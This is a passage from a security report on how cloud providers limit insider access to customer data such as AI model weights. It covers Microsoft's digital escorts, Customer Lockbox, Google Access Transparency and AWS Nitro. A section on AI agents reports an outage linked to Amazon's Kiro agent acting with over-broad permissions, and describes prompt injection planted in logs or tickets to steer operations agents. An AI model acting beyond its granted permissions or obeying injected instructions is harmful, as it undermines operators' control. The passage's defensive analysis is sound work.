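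When all engineers use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, an outside attacker who can break into one can probably break into another and approve the request from there, without having to persuade anyone. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues propose that the person making the request also confirm it on a secured phone. This would not stop a malicious employee, who would confirm their own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the phone with a second person's approval.

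### What Microsoft and Amazon publish

According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, engineers must pass screening, complete training and get management approval before they can have an account on a service team. They repeat the training every year and the screening every two years, and lose their eligibility if they fail either. The account carries no administrative rights. Engineers request those through an internal tool called Lockbox, which automatically rejects requests outside the engineer's role and sends the rest to a reviewer. Customers have no say in these requests unless they have enabled a separate product, Customer Lockbox. Engineers connect from special workstations with limited software and locked-down USB ports, which make it harder to remove data.

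AWS puts more emphasis on tracing every action to a person. It has no shared team accounts. Software on each server quickly sends event records to the security team, which gets an alert if the software stops. AWS requires more than one person's approval for sensitive operations, but does not list those operations. AWS's *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data* adds that the person who requests access cannot also approve it.

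AWS also requires a service such as S3 to present cryptographic proof that the customer authorized an operation before it can use the customer's encryption key, so a colleague's approval is not enough. This gives less protection where the customer has already granted a service standing permission, as with custom models on Bedrock.

Neither Microsoft's overview nor AWS's page on operator access gives a typical duration for temporary access or describes an emergency route, though both companies presumably have one. This makes their rules harder to assess than Google's, because a malicious employee would look at the exceptions first.

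### AI agents in production

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, went down in one of AWS's 39 regions. The *Financial Times* linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In a statement TechTarget dated to February 20, 2026, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. AWS told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent working with an engineer's permissions can do whatever a misconfigured role allows.

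The interruption was small, and Amazon says no customers asked about it. But the company responded with "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that some production access had not required it before. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer. Amazon's retail business, which had its own outages, planned a stricter rule. According to Fortune (2026), AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior colleagues.

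*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an agent proposed a fix and an engineer had to confirm it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expected this requirement to change as confidence in agents grew, and in some cases it already has. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses a remedy. It handles minor incidents alone, but a human has to approve the remedy for critical operations.

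Google's rules for these agents resemble its rules for people. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and gets permissions only when it needs them. A control system does a dry run of each action, checks that it relates to an open incident, and asks a human for approval if the risk looks high. Engineers can also halt all the agents at once. However, *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser on the same program, says that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions. It doesn't specify whether this includes customers' files, though monitoring data would probably be enough for most repairs.

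An agent can't be bribed, but an attacker might be able to steer it by planting instructions in the logs or tickets it reads. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks. The control system limits the damage by restricting agents to a fixed set of tools, such as one that redirects traffic. Even an agent tricked into trying to copy a file would have difficulty doing so with such tools.

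Code review may be affected more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers must approve (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share was 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineers cannot review four to ten times as much code line by line, and that trying to do so leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. They want engineers to review designs and policies instead, while one AI agent writes the code and another tests or reviews it.

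Many companies don't separate writing code from reviewing it when they use AI agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

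Binary Authorization would still work as designed under these conditions, because it checks that an approval exists, but the approval would be less reliable. Tired reviewers are careless, and two agents built on the same model may overlook the same things, so the second check is not independent of the first. An engineer could also hide a few malicious lines for the storage service in a large AI-generated change that no human was likely to read closely.

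## Citizenship and location rules: Microsoft's digital escorts

Governments often restrict who may maintain the clouds they rent. The US Defense Department requires anyone working with its most sensitive unclassified data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. But many of the engineers who know how to repair Microsoft's cloud live in China, India or the European Union. For about a decade, the company met the requirement by having Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter commands that engineers abroad had written.

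ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025. Nobody has shown that a foreign engineer used it to attack the government, and none of the reporting concerns model weights. But a provider's global staff also maintain the servers that hold weights, and an AI developer might well ask for a similar safeguard.

### What the rules required

The Defense Department sorts cloud data into impact levels. Microsoft used escorts at Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. For the data that escorts dealt with, the department's cloud requirements included the rule that "No Foreign persons may have such access."

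Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a federal program that has assessed cloud providers since 2011. FedRAMP does not require staff to be US citizens, but an agency can add that condition to its contract. Providers must show how they will ensure that staff have the right access authorizations and background screening.

The use of escorts came from older guidelines on maintenance in places such as restricted government offices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal standards, recommended that repair workers without clearances or US citizenship have an escort who was cleared, authorized and "technically qualified". An escort who knows little about servers can still stop an office visitor from opening the wrong cabinet, but an online visitor does everything through commands, and an escort who can't read them can supervise very little.

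Export-control law restricts access to some data regardless of who the customer is. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, showing controlled technical data to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. The regulations treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons, along with citizens. Since 2020, sending or storing unclassified technical data has generally not counted as an export if the data stays encrypted from end to end and the sender does not deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. That exception covers an archived model but not a running one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended its own export controls to the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind it.

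### How an escorted repair worked

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud directly. Crowley said the labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy objected that the plan was too risky, but said Crowley and the head of Microsoft's cloud platform dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

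An engineer, for example in China, filed a ticket to take on a job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system with limited inspection.

Staffing companies supplied many of the escorts. One such company, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Its job advertisement offered $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica. Applicants needed a valid secret clearance, but technical skills were mostly "nice to have". Many escorts had come from the military and already held clearances. Insight Global said it evaluates candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trains the people it hires.

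Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh", an escort would have no idea what it really did. A current escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

The control failed at its own purpose because an escort who doesn't understand a command has no basis for refusing it, so the engineer could do almost anything the escort's permissions allowed. Erickson said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from viewing passwords, customer data and personal information, and that their presence provided "a recording and a witness". Keeping files off a shared screen takes less expertise than judging code, so the escorts may have done that reasonably well. But a command can also copy data to somewhere the engineer can reach later.

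Suppose the engineer wanted a model's weights. A command that copies a folder to another storage address looks like an ordinary backup, and the escort may not know whether the address belongs to the customer. If the command runs under the escort's account, the server's log will show that the escort, an American with a security clearance, copied the folder.

### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft said that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that escorts received specific training. The first claim is accurate in the narrow sense that the escorts entered the commands. The company also cited automated code reviews and its internal Lockbox tool, where an employee in the United States reviews requests. A competent reviewer could have made up for some of what the escorts lacked. But Microsoft would not explain how the review worked, and approving an access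 request does not mean checking every command that follows.

Fox News' *Espionage attempts by Iran and China uncovered* also reported the defense that everyone with privileged access must pass a federally approved background check. Under this arrangement, the escort had the privileged access, so the check covered the escort, who pasted the commands, but not necessarily the person who wrote them.

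Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the program, told ProPublica that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. The current escort expected Microsoft to catch a malicious change, but had "no idea" whether it would do so before the change caused damage.

### What the government knew

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025 to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency. In a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who request access. The plan does not mention foreign engineers, China, or the possibility that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.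 An official might have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean new employees in the United States who were still waiting to be screened.

DISA accepted the plan. When ProPublica first asked about escorts, a spokesperson contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and found nobody who knew about them. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of them either and called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

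The process also included an outside assessor, Kratos, but Microsoft chose and paid it, as FedRAMP requires of providers. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos rejected a former Microsoft employee's suggestion that its approval was for sale. It did not answer a question about whether its assessors knew the unscreened workers could be foreign.

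At least one person, former Insight Global contractor Tom Schiller, had tried to warn the government, contacting a Defense Department hotline and several lawmakers in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred the matter to management.

A week after its first article, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used escorts in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian agencies. Customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Justice's Antitrust Division used the service for investigations and litigation. FedRAMP had approved the service for "moderate" impact data, whose loss could have serious effects. FedRAMP has no general citizenship rule, so using foreign engineers was not necessarily a violation, but it gave them detailed knowledge of government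 systems.

### From a promise to a law

Three days after the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support Defense Department clouds. It later promised "similar steps" for the civilian service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. In August, however, his department told ProPublica that using escorted foreigners for infrastructure support "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country of origin. These workers would be able to view systems but not operate them.

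Later that month, Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, such a letter is less serious than a cure notice, which can lead to contracts being terminated. Hegseth also ordered a third-party audit of the escort program and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security.

In September 2025 the department revised its requirements for cloud providers. Foreign maintenance staff must now come from "non-adversarial countries", and escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted person, including country of origin, and record the commands and changed settings, ProPublica reported. If an escort misses something, investigators can still use the logs to connect a command with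 the engineer who supplied it.

Congress then added a ban to the annual defense policy act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. According to ProPublica, Section 1692 covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and bars both direct and indirect access to the department's cloud systems. Indirect access would include dictating commands to someone else.

Published accounts disagree about whether the ban depends on citizenship or location. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, even under American supervision. But this description closely matches an earlier amendment by Representative Elise Stefanik, which applied to any "citizen of a foreign country of concern". The House Armed Services Committee's *THE FY26 NDAA* summarizes the final measure as applying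 to "individuals in covered nations", and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes people "physically located" in them. The section's title in Stefanik's version also referred to people who were not citizens of the United States or allied countries, while the final title refers only to "certain individuals".

Location is therefore the more likely test. If so, section 1692 would bar an American working from Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle. The department's older rule would still keep the Chinese citizen away from its most sensitive data, unless they were a permanent resident.

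The act required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years. There appears to be no public account of the first briefing. In a 2026 podcast episode, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

Two other sections of the act deal with insiders and AI more directly. Section 1513, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, requires a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and it defines those systems to include model weights. The requirements will apply to contractors that develop, store or host the systems, and the strictest are meant to give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section sets no citizenship or location test, and it lists insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce.

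Section 1623 writes the department's existing insider threat program into permanent law. The program is supposed to detect unauthorized access to the department's information systems and must be fully operational by October 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

All these measures apply to government systems or to AI that the Defense Department buys. A developer that rents GPUs in the commercial cloud gets no comparable promise about who will maintain them.

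### The European versions

European customers have the opposite worry, that American staff or the US government could reach their data. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Amazon said that only EU residents located in the EU would operate the service, and that it would gradually move to employing only EU citizens there. These employees have access to a copy of the source code so they can keep the service running if it is cut off from the rest of Amazon.

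Microsoft chose an arrangement closer to escorting. In June 2025, a month before ProPublica's first article, it announced that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor all remote access by its engineers to the systems that hold European customers' data, and that a tamper-evident log would record the sessions. An engineer in the United States could still do the work. Whether this is better than the Pentagon arrangement depends mostly on whether the European monitors understand what they are watching, and Microsoft did not say in its announcement what technical qualifications they would need.

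| Rules | Who may do the work | Where they must be |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, levels 4 and 5 | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents; others only under escort | Not in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| FedRAMP | Screened staff; no general citizenship rule | No general rule for staff |
| US arms export rules | US persons, unless the government licenses others | No fixed place, but sending data abroad can itself be an export |
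| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | EU residents, with a planned move to EU citizens | In the EU |
| Microsoft's European cloud | Any authorized engineer, with a European resident monitoring | Engineer anywhere, monitor in Europe |

These staffing rules don't remove the parent company's obligations under American law. They also restrict the people who operate a system more than the people who write its software. Crowley made a similar point to FedRAMP's leaders a decade ago, when he asked an official whether only US citizens had worked on a product the government bought from another vendor. The official couldn't be sure. Crowley was arguing for accepting foreign engineers, but the official's uncertainty could equally be a reason to inspect the software more closely.

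### What nationality predicts

The strongest argument for location rules is that governments can coerce staff who live in their countries. Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data, and Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would struggle to resist a direct request from the security forces. An engineer in Seattle can refuse such a request more safely than one in Shanghai, although relatives in China may still give officials leverage. But Erickson saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees based in other countries. That view seems reasonable for most countries but hard to defend for China.

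It is much harder to say how far citizenship and clearances reduce the risk from everyone else. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Edward Snowden were all American citizens with clearances when they took secrets from US intelligence agencies. Vetting can therefore fail, but there is no way to tell how often it works, because nobody can count the spies it turned away or deterred.

Barring engineers by location would leave much of the risk in place even if location strongly predicted it. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 engineers, 100 work in a country where each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and the other 900 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of malicious engineers is 0.1 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. Barring the 100 would therefore cut the total by only about half, even though each is ten times as likely to be malicious. The real rates are unknown.

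These rules do not stop some threats. Storm-0558 forged its access from outside Microsoft, so the nationality of the company's staff made no difference. Linwei Ding was employed in California while copying Google's files, so a rule based only on location would not have excluded him. North Korean workers have also faked their location, getting remote jobs at hundreds of American companies by using stolen identities and having accomplices keep their work laptops in the United States.

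Clearances may even help an adversary choose whom to approach. Around the time Microsoft was developing the escort system, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole records on more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for federal clearances. A foreign intelligence service could search such records for people with money troubles, and some escorts earned $18 an hour. There is no public evidence that anyone approached an escort.

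Erickson said that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the Microsoft staff who work on it know how to fix it. If the rules exclude those staff because they are abroad, Microsoft has to train a second team, and it may also have to pay Americans to work nights that colleagues in Asia would have covered during the day. Using an escort keeps the original team involved but adds a delay while the escort picks up the ticket and joins the call. Microsoft does not appear to have published figures for either the added cost or the delay.

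Other providers' answers cast some doubt on whether the cost was prohibitive. Google told ProPublica that it had no escort program, and that staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements supported its sensitive public-sector systems. AWS said only that it did not use personnel in China for federal contracts, and Oracle said only that it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Neither statement rules out using engineers in other foreign countries.

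The Pentagon's demand for technically qualified escorts fixes the central flaw but removes much of the saving. An escort who can judge an engineer's commands must know the system nearly as well as the engineer does, and Microsoft adopted escorts to avoid hiring many people with both that knowledge and a clearance. It may still need fewer of them than it would for a full American team, because checking a repair usually takes less time than devising one.

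## Customer approval and access logs: Azure Customer Lockbox and Google Access Transparency

The Pentagon relied on Microsoft's escorts to watch engineers, but some cloud products let customers do part of that job themselves. With Customer Lockbox for Azure, the customer can approve or refuse an engineer's request to see the customer's data. Google uses Access Approval to ask for the customer's consent and Access Transparency to give the customer a log of what Google's staff accessed.

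### A support ticket on Azure

Suppose that a developer keeps its weights in Azure's storage service, and one morning its GPU server fails to load them. An employee can't find the fault and opens a support ticket. Microsoft describes what happens next:

1. A support engineer tries the standard tools and the diagnostic data that Azure generates anyway. Most support work needs nothing more.
2. If that fails, the engineer, or a colleague who takes over the ticket, requests extra rights from a just-in-time access system. The system considers how much the request covers, which permissions it involves and how the engineer logged in. It may also require approval from a manager at Microsoft.
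3. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's approvers. For a single storage account, these are the owners of the subscription it belongs to, or people to whom the customer has given a special approver role.
4. An approver logs in to Azure, reads the request and the original ticket, and approves or denies it. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
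5. After an approval, the engineer has access for the period stated in the request. The customer's activity log contains entries for the request and the approval.

Approvers must already hold their role when Azure starts to process a Customer Lockbox request. An owner who activates the role later cannot approve that request. This can be a problem for careful customers, who often have their administrators activate such roles only when needed.

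The activity log entries that Microsoft describes show that someone created, approved or denied a request, or that it expired, but not which files the engineer then opened. Microsoft 365, the company's office software, has a separate lockbox that, according to Microsoft, also logs what the engineer did, under the name "Microsoft Operator". This lockbox covers email, documents and conversations with the Copilot assistant. It gives customers 12 hours to respond to a request and limits access to four hours.

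### The same ticket on Google Cloud

If the developer kept its weights in Google's Cloud Storage and had turned on Access Approval, the engineer would need the developer's consent there too. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the customer learns of a request by email or through a message to its software. The request includes a reason and, for a support ticket, a case number. The customer can choose a person, a group or a software account as the approver. The approver sets when the approval expires, and the customer can revoke it early.

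A cryptographic signature lets the customer check later that nobody has altered the request. By default, the signing key belongs to Google, as Google Cloud's *(Optional) Configure Access Approval with a custom signing key* explains, so the signature is poor evidence that Google itself has not altered the request. Customers can supply their own key instead, and the evidence is strongest if they keep that key outside Google's cloud.

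When a Google engineer opens a customer's file, Access Transparency adds an entry to the customer's log. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives a sample entry in which an engineer based in the United States reads a stored file while working from Canada. The entry identifies the file, time, support case and approval request, but not the engineer.

The justification field contains one of five codes. For the failed server, it would contain the code for customer-initiated support and the case number. The other codes cover Google-initiated maintenance, responses to outage alerts, reviews for security or abuse, and legal demands. The maintenance code is hard to check because Google doesn't share the internal ticket numbers behind it.

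Entries can also make access look more extensive than it was. The common label "DATA_READ" means that the person had permission to read customer data, not that they read any. If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent made the access rather than a person, and the entry has question marks in place of the countries.

### Which AI services are covered

Microsoft's mid-2025 list of services that support Customer Lockbox includes storage, virtual machines, OpenAI's models, AI Search and a group of products called Azure AI Services. It doesn't mention Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to train and host their own models, or Foundry by name. *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (Miller, 2026), an analyst's report, confirmed that the lockbox covered storage, virtual machines and OpenAI's models but not every Azure service. Customers using a model from a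 developer other than OpenAI through Foundry would have to ask Microsoft whether the lockbox covers it.

Access Transparency covers Cloud Storage and Google's virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes* show that Google added full support for TPUs, its own AI processors, in September 2025. Access Transparency also covers Gemini Enterprise, an AI product for companies, but Google Cloud's *Enable Access Transparency* says customers must avoid "global" data stores to get complete logs.

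Google's main AI platform, long known as Vertex AI, now appears on the list as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but Google Cloud warns that staff access "isn't always logged". In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* listed a service for running AI agents among the gaps in coverage. That service gained support the following month.

A more important gap was that, in June 2026, Google Cloud still made an exception for custom containers that serve custom-trained models. A container packages software with everything it needs to run, so this exception affects developers who bring both their own serving software and their own weights. They could instead rent ordinary virtual machines, for which Google lists no such gap, but they would have to manage more of the system themselves. According to Google Cloud, Access Approval also covered Vertex AI in mid-2025, with restrictions.

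| Product | Default | Cost and conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Customer Lockbox | Off; an administrator must enable it for the whole organization | Free with an Azure support plan | The engineer waits for an answer, for up to four days |
| Google Access Approval | Off | Requires Access Transparency | The engineer waits for an answer, except in emergencies |
| Google Access Transparency | On | No charge for the logs | Near real time |

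Google recently changed the default for Access Transparency. In September 2025, customers still had to turn it on themselves. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* lists a Standard, Enhanced or Premium support plan as a condition for enabling it, a condition that may be left over from that time. On Azure, according to Miller, customers who buy their support from another company may not be able to use Customer Lockbox.

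### The published exclusions

Both companies publish lists of cases in which staff can see data without a lockbox request or a log entry. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Provider | Exclusion | Example with weights or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Emergencies, such as a major outage or a risk of data loss | An engineer opens a failing storage system to rescue the weights on it |
| Microsoft | Urgent investigations of security or abuse incidents | An investigator reads prompts from an account that seems to be writing malware |
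| Microsoft | Accidental exposure during troubleshooting | A network engineer records traffic that happens to contain unencrypted prompts |
| Microsoft | Legal demands from outside | Microsoft hands over a user's prompts under a warrant |
| Google | Access that the law forbids Google to disclose | Google hands over the same prompts under a secret order |
| Google | Access under permissions that the customer granted | A Google consultant, whom the developer added to its project, downloads the weights |
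| Google | Access that does not target customer data | An engineer calculates the average size of many customers' database records, some of which contain prompts |
| Google | Names of resources | An engineer sees that a storage folder has the name "new-model-weights" |
| Google | Standard automated systems running reviewed code | A program reads the whole weights file to check it for corruption |

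The companies differ most on emergencies. On Azure, an emergency triggers no lockbox request. Microsoft says these events are rare, most don't require customer data, and outside auditors check its controls. Google Cloud approves the request automatically but still logs the access, so the customer can't refuse but can find out afterward. Google also logs the legal demands it is allowed to disclose, so customers may learn of those too.

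Microsoft says the accidental exposures it excludes from Customer Lockbox rarely involve meaningful quantities of data, but even a small quantity of prompt data may be enough to do harm. The exclusion could also matter for weights if the developer's servers copy them to one another unencrypted. A ten-gigabit connection carries up to 75 gigabytes a minute, so a full recording of one minute's traffic could contain 7.5% of a one-terabyte model. Encrypting the traffic would keep the weights in such a recording unreadable.

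Google's exclusion for automated systems is the broadest, since software reads customers' files all the time. If a person uses an automated system to access content indirectly, Google Cloud counts it as human access, so an engineer who had a program copy the weights should still appear in the log. In practice, this depends on Google's code reviewers noticing the copying. The permissions exclusion is easier for customers to deal with, because Google's ordinary audit logs record what the consultant did if the customer has enabled them.

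### What the approver can judge

In the example, the approver learns that an engineer wants to open a storage account because a server can't load a file. The reason is plausible, but the approver can't easily tell whether the engineer needs the file's contents or only its size and some error messages. That depends on how Azure's storage works internally, which the engineer knows and the customer doesn't. Microsoft's escorts had a similar problem, but they saw the commands, while a Lockbox approver has to decide before the engineer has typed any.

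An engineer planning a theft would probably wait for a customer to report a real fault before requesting access. If that request looks just like an honest one, an approver who refuses 2% of honest requests would stop only 2% of such thefts.

Approvers also have good reason to say yes, because the developer's service is down and refusing may keep it down. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, which covers a related product for controlling the use of encryption keys, warns customers that denying access for Google's own maintenance makes services less reliable and hinders recovery from outages. Miller worries about alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them closely, and recommends sending each request only to someone responsible for the system concerned.

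Time limits don't help much with weights, since an hour is long enough to copy a one-terabyte file four times.

Approval works better against an engineer who has no support ticket to cite. Google suggests that customers could accept only requests that cite customer-initiated support. Because a software account can act as approver, a customer could have a program check each case number against its own open tickets. This would stop a request with an invented case number, but not one that misuses a genuine case.

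The developer could sometimes avoid the decision by testing the server with a file of random numbers in the same format as the weights. If the server also fails to load that file, the engineer can investigate it instead of the weights.

### What an empty log proves

If the developer finds no entries in a year of Access Transparency logs, the most likely explanation is that nobody at Google opened its files. But the log would also be empty if Google had handed over prompts under a secret order, or if staff had looked at the model only inside a custom container on Vertex AI. An intruder with forged credentials, as in the Storm-0558 case, would not appear in it either, since any trace would be in the ordinary audit log.

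Google's software writes the Access Transparency log, and customers have no independent record to compare it with. An employee who read files without using the tools that write to the log would leave no entry. An empty log is therefore better evidence against casual snooping than against careful theft, because a careful thief would look for a way to avoid those tools.

Anthropic offers a similar log to some customers who send prompts to it directly. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* states more explicitly that an empty log means no person at Anthropic has viewed the content it covers, though automated systems may have processed it. Entries can take two business days to appear, so an empty log on Friday does not rule out access on Thursday.

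Anthropic is also testing a signed, append-only log. Customers can check it on their own computers and should be able to detect entries that Anthropic later changed or removed, but not accesses that it never recorded. The log doesn't cover Claude on Bedrock, Foundry or Google's managed service, so customers there have only what the cloud provider offers.

### A test that customers can run

A developer can at least check that the normal process works. On Google Cloud, it could create a separate project containing a large file of random numbers in place of weights, and turn on Access Approval with its own signing key. It could then open a ticket about a fault that support staff can't diagnose without reading the file. The developer may have to persist, because support engineers solve most tickets without customer data.

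The developer would deny the first request and check that the log shows no access to the file. It would then approve a second request for a short period and compare the new log entry with the approval. The file, case number and approval number should match, and the time of access should fall within the approved period. Google Cloud's *Validate an approved request signature* explains how to check the approval's signature. The developer could also measure how long the log entry took to arrive.

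On Azure, the developer could deny one request, let another expire and approve a third, then check the activity log for all three outcomes. The developer would learn less about what the engineer did after the approval, since the Lockbox entries don't list the files accessed.

The test involves an honest engineer using the usual tools. If the developer denies a request and the log stays empty, that suggests the engineer respected the refusal, but someone else might still have been able to get in another way. A customer can't stage a provider's emergency or a secret court order, so most of the exclusions remain untested. A good result for Cloud Storage also doesn't apply to a model running on Vertex AI, because the coverage is different.

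### What Microsoft could learn without opening files

In 2025, Microsoft investigated a customer and says it did so without looking at the customer's data. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this use.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president stated that the company had never accessed the Israeli defense ministry's content (Smith, 2025). The investigators instead used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. In September, Microsoft disabled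 some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

Provider staff could tell from storage bills roughly how much data an AI developer keeps and in which country, and from GPU bills when it is training a large model or how heavily customers are using one. They would not need a lockbox request to see these bills, because the provider's billing records are not customer content.

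Business records are much less useful for showing what the files contain. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The limit he described is a promise, not a technical barrier. The lockbox exclusion for abuse incidents does not seem to allow such access here, because it covers emergencies that need urgent action and this review took months.

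In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The September findings concerned surveillance, so they don't contradict this. Still, investigators who don't open a customer's files can easily miss what the customer does with them, so a provider's negative findings should be read with caution.

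Microsoft completed the review in June 2026. The review's factual findings had not changed, according to an extract from *The Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data. Microsoft promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Outsiders cannot confirm that Microsoft did not access the files. If the ministry had a log of staff access, only the ministry and Microsoft could compare it with Microsoft's statements.

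### What Amazon offers instead

AWS does not appear to have a lockbox. It promises that its operations never require it to access, copy or move a customer's data without the customer's knowledge and authorization. Its support staff work through special roles, and each use of those roles appears in CloudTrail, a log of activity in the customer's account. CloudTrail also shows when one AWS service uses another on the customer's behalf, for example to decrypt a file.

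AWS acknowledges that its staff may need to troubleshoot internal systems that store or process customer data. It describes additional restrictions and monitoring for this work, but does not mention asking the customer for approval or recording the access in the customer's log. An AWS customer may therefore have less to inspect than a Google customer when an engineer works on the storage service itself.

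AWS relies more on designing services for zero operator access. Its examples include its key management service and virtual servers, but not S3, where a developer would normally store model weights.

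## Removing operator login: the AWS Nitro System and Bedrock's Mantle engine

AWS launched its Nitro server design in 2017. According to AWS (2024), Nitro underlies every kind of virtual server the company has introduced since the start of 2018. AWS's main promise about Nitro is that its own staff cannot log in to the physical machine. AWS extends this promise to Bedrock, its managed AI service, through Mantle, the software that runs Bedrock's models.

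### From a host with a shell to one without

On an older kind of host, the hypervisor shares the server with a general-purpose operating system, often a version of Linux. That system runs the disk and network drivers and gives administrators a shell, where they can type any command. Engineers can use the shell to diagnose faults, but they can also use it to read the memory of every customer's virtual machine.

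Nitro removes this operating system and divides its work among three components. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains each one.

Nitro Cards are small computers attached to a server's main board, with their own processors and firmware. They handle storage and networking and encrypt data as it passes through. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where AWS says neither its operators nor software on the main processors can reach them. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's only connection to the control plane. It accepts a fixed set of requests, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine, checks whether the sender is allowed to make each one, and logs it.

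The Nitro Security Chip protects the firmware. When the server starts, the chip holds the main processors in reset until the controller has checked the code they will load. After that, the chip stops software on those processors from rewriting the code. This matters most on bare-metal servers, where a customer controls the main processors directly. The controller also checks its own software, and if it finds a change, the server goes out of service before it hosts any customer.

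The Nitro Hypervisor does little more than divide memory and processors among virtual machines and assign them devices, including GPUs. It has no shell, network connection or general-purpose file system, so an attacker who found a bug in it would have few tools to work with. On a GPU server, the hypervisor still controls the main memory that the weights pass through, but Nitro has no command that would show this memory to a person.

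### Repairing a server that nobody can enter

Suppose a developer's GPU server keeps losing its connection to a disk. On an older host, an engineer would log in, read the system's logs and perhaps restart a driver. On a Nitro host, the engineer can only send administrative requests that AWS programmed in advance, none of which returns customer data. If the fault is in Nitro's own software, AWS can install a fix as a signed update while customers' machines keep running.

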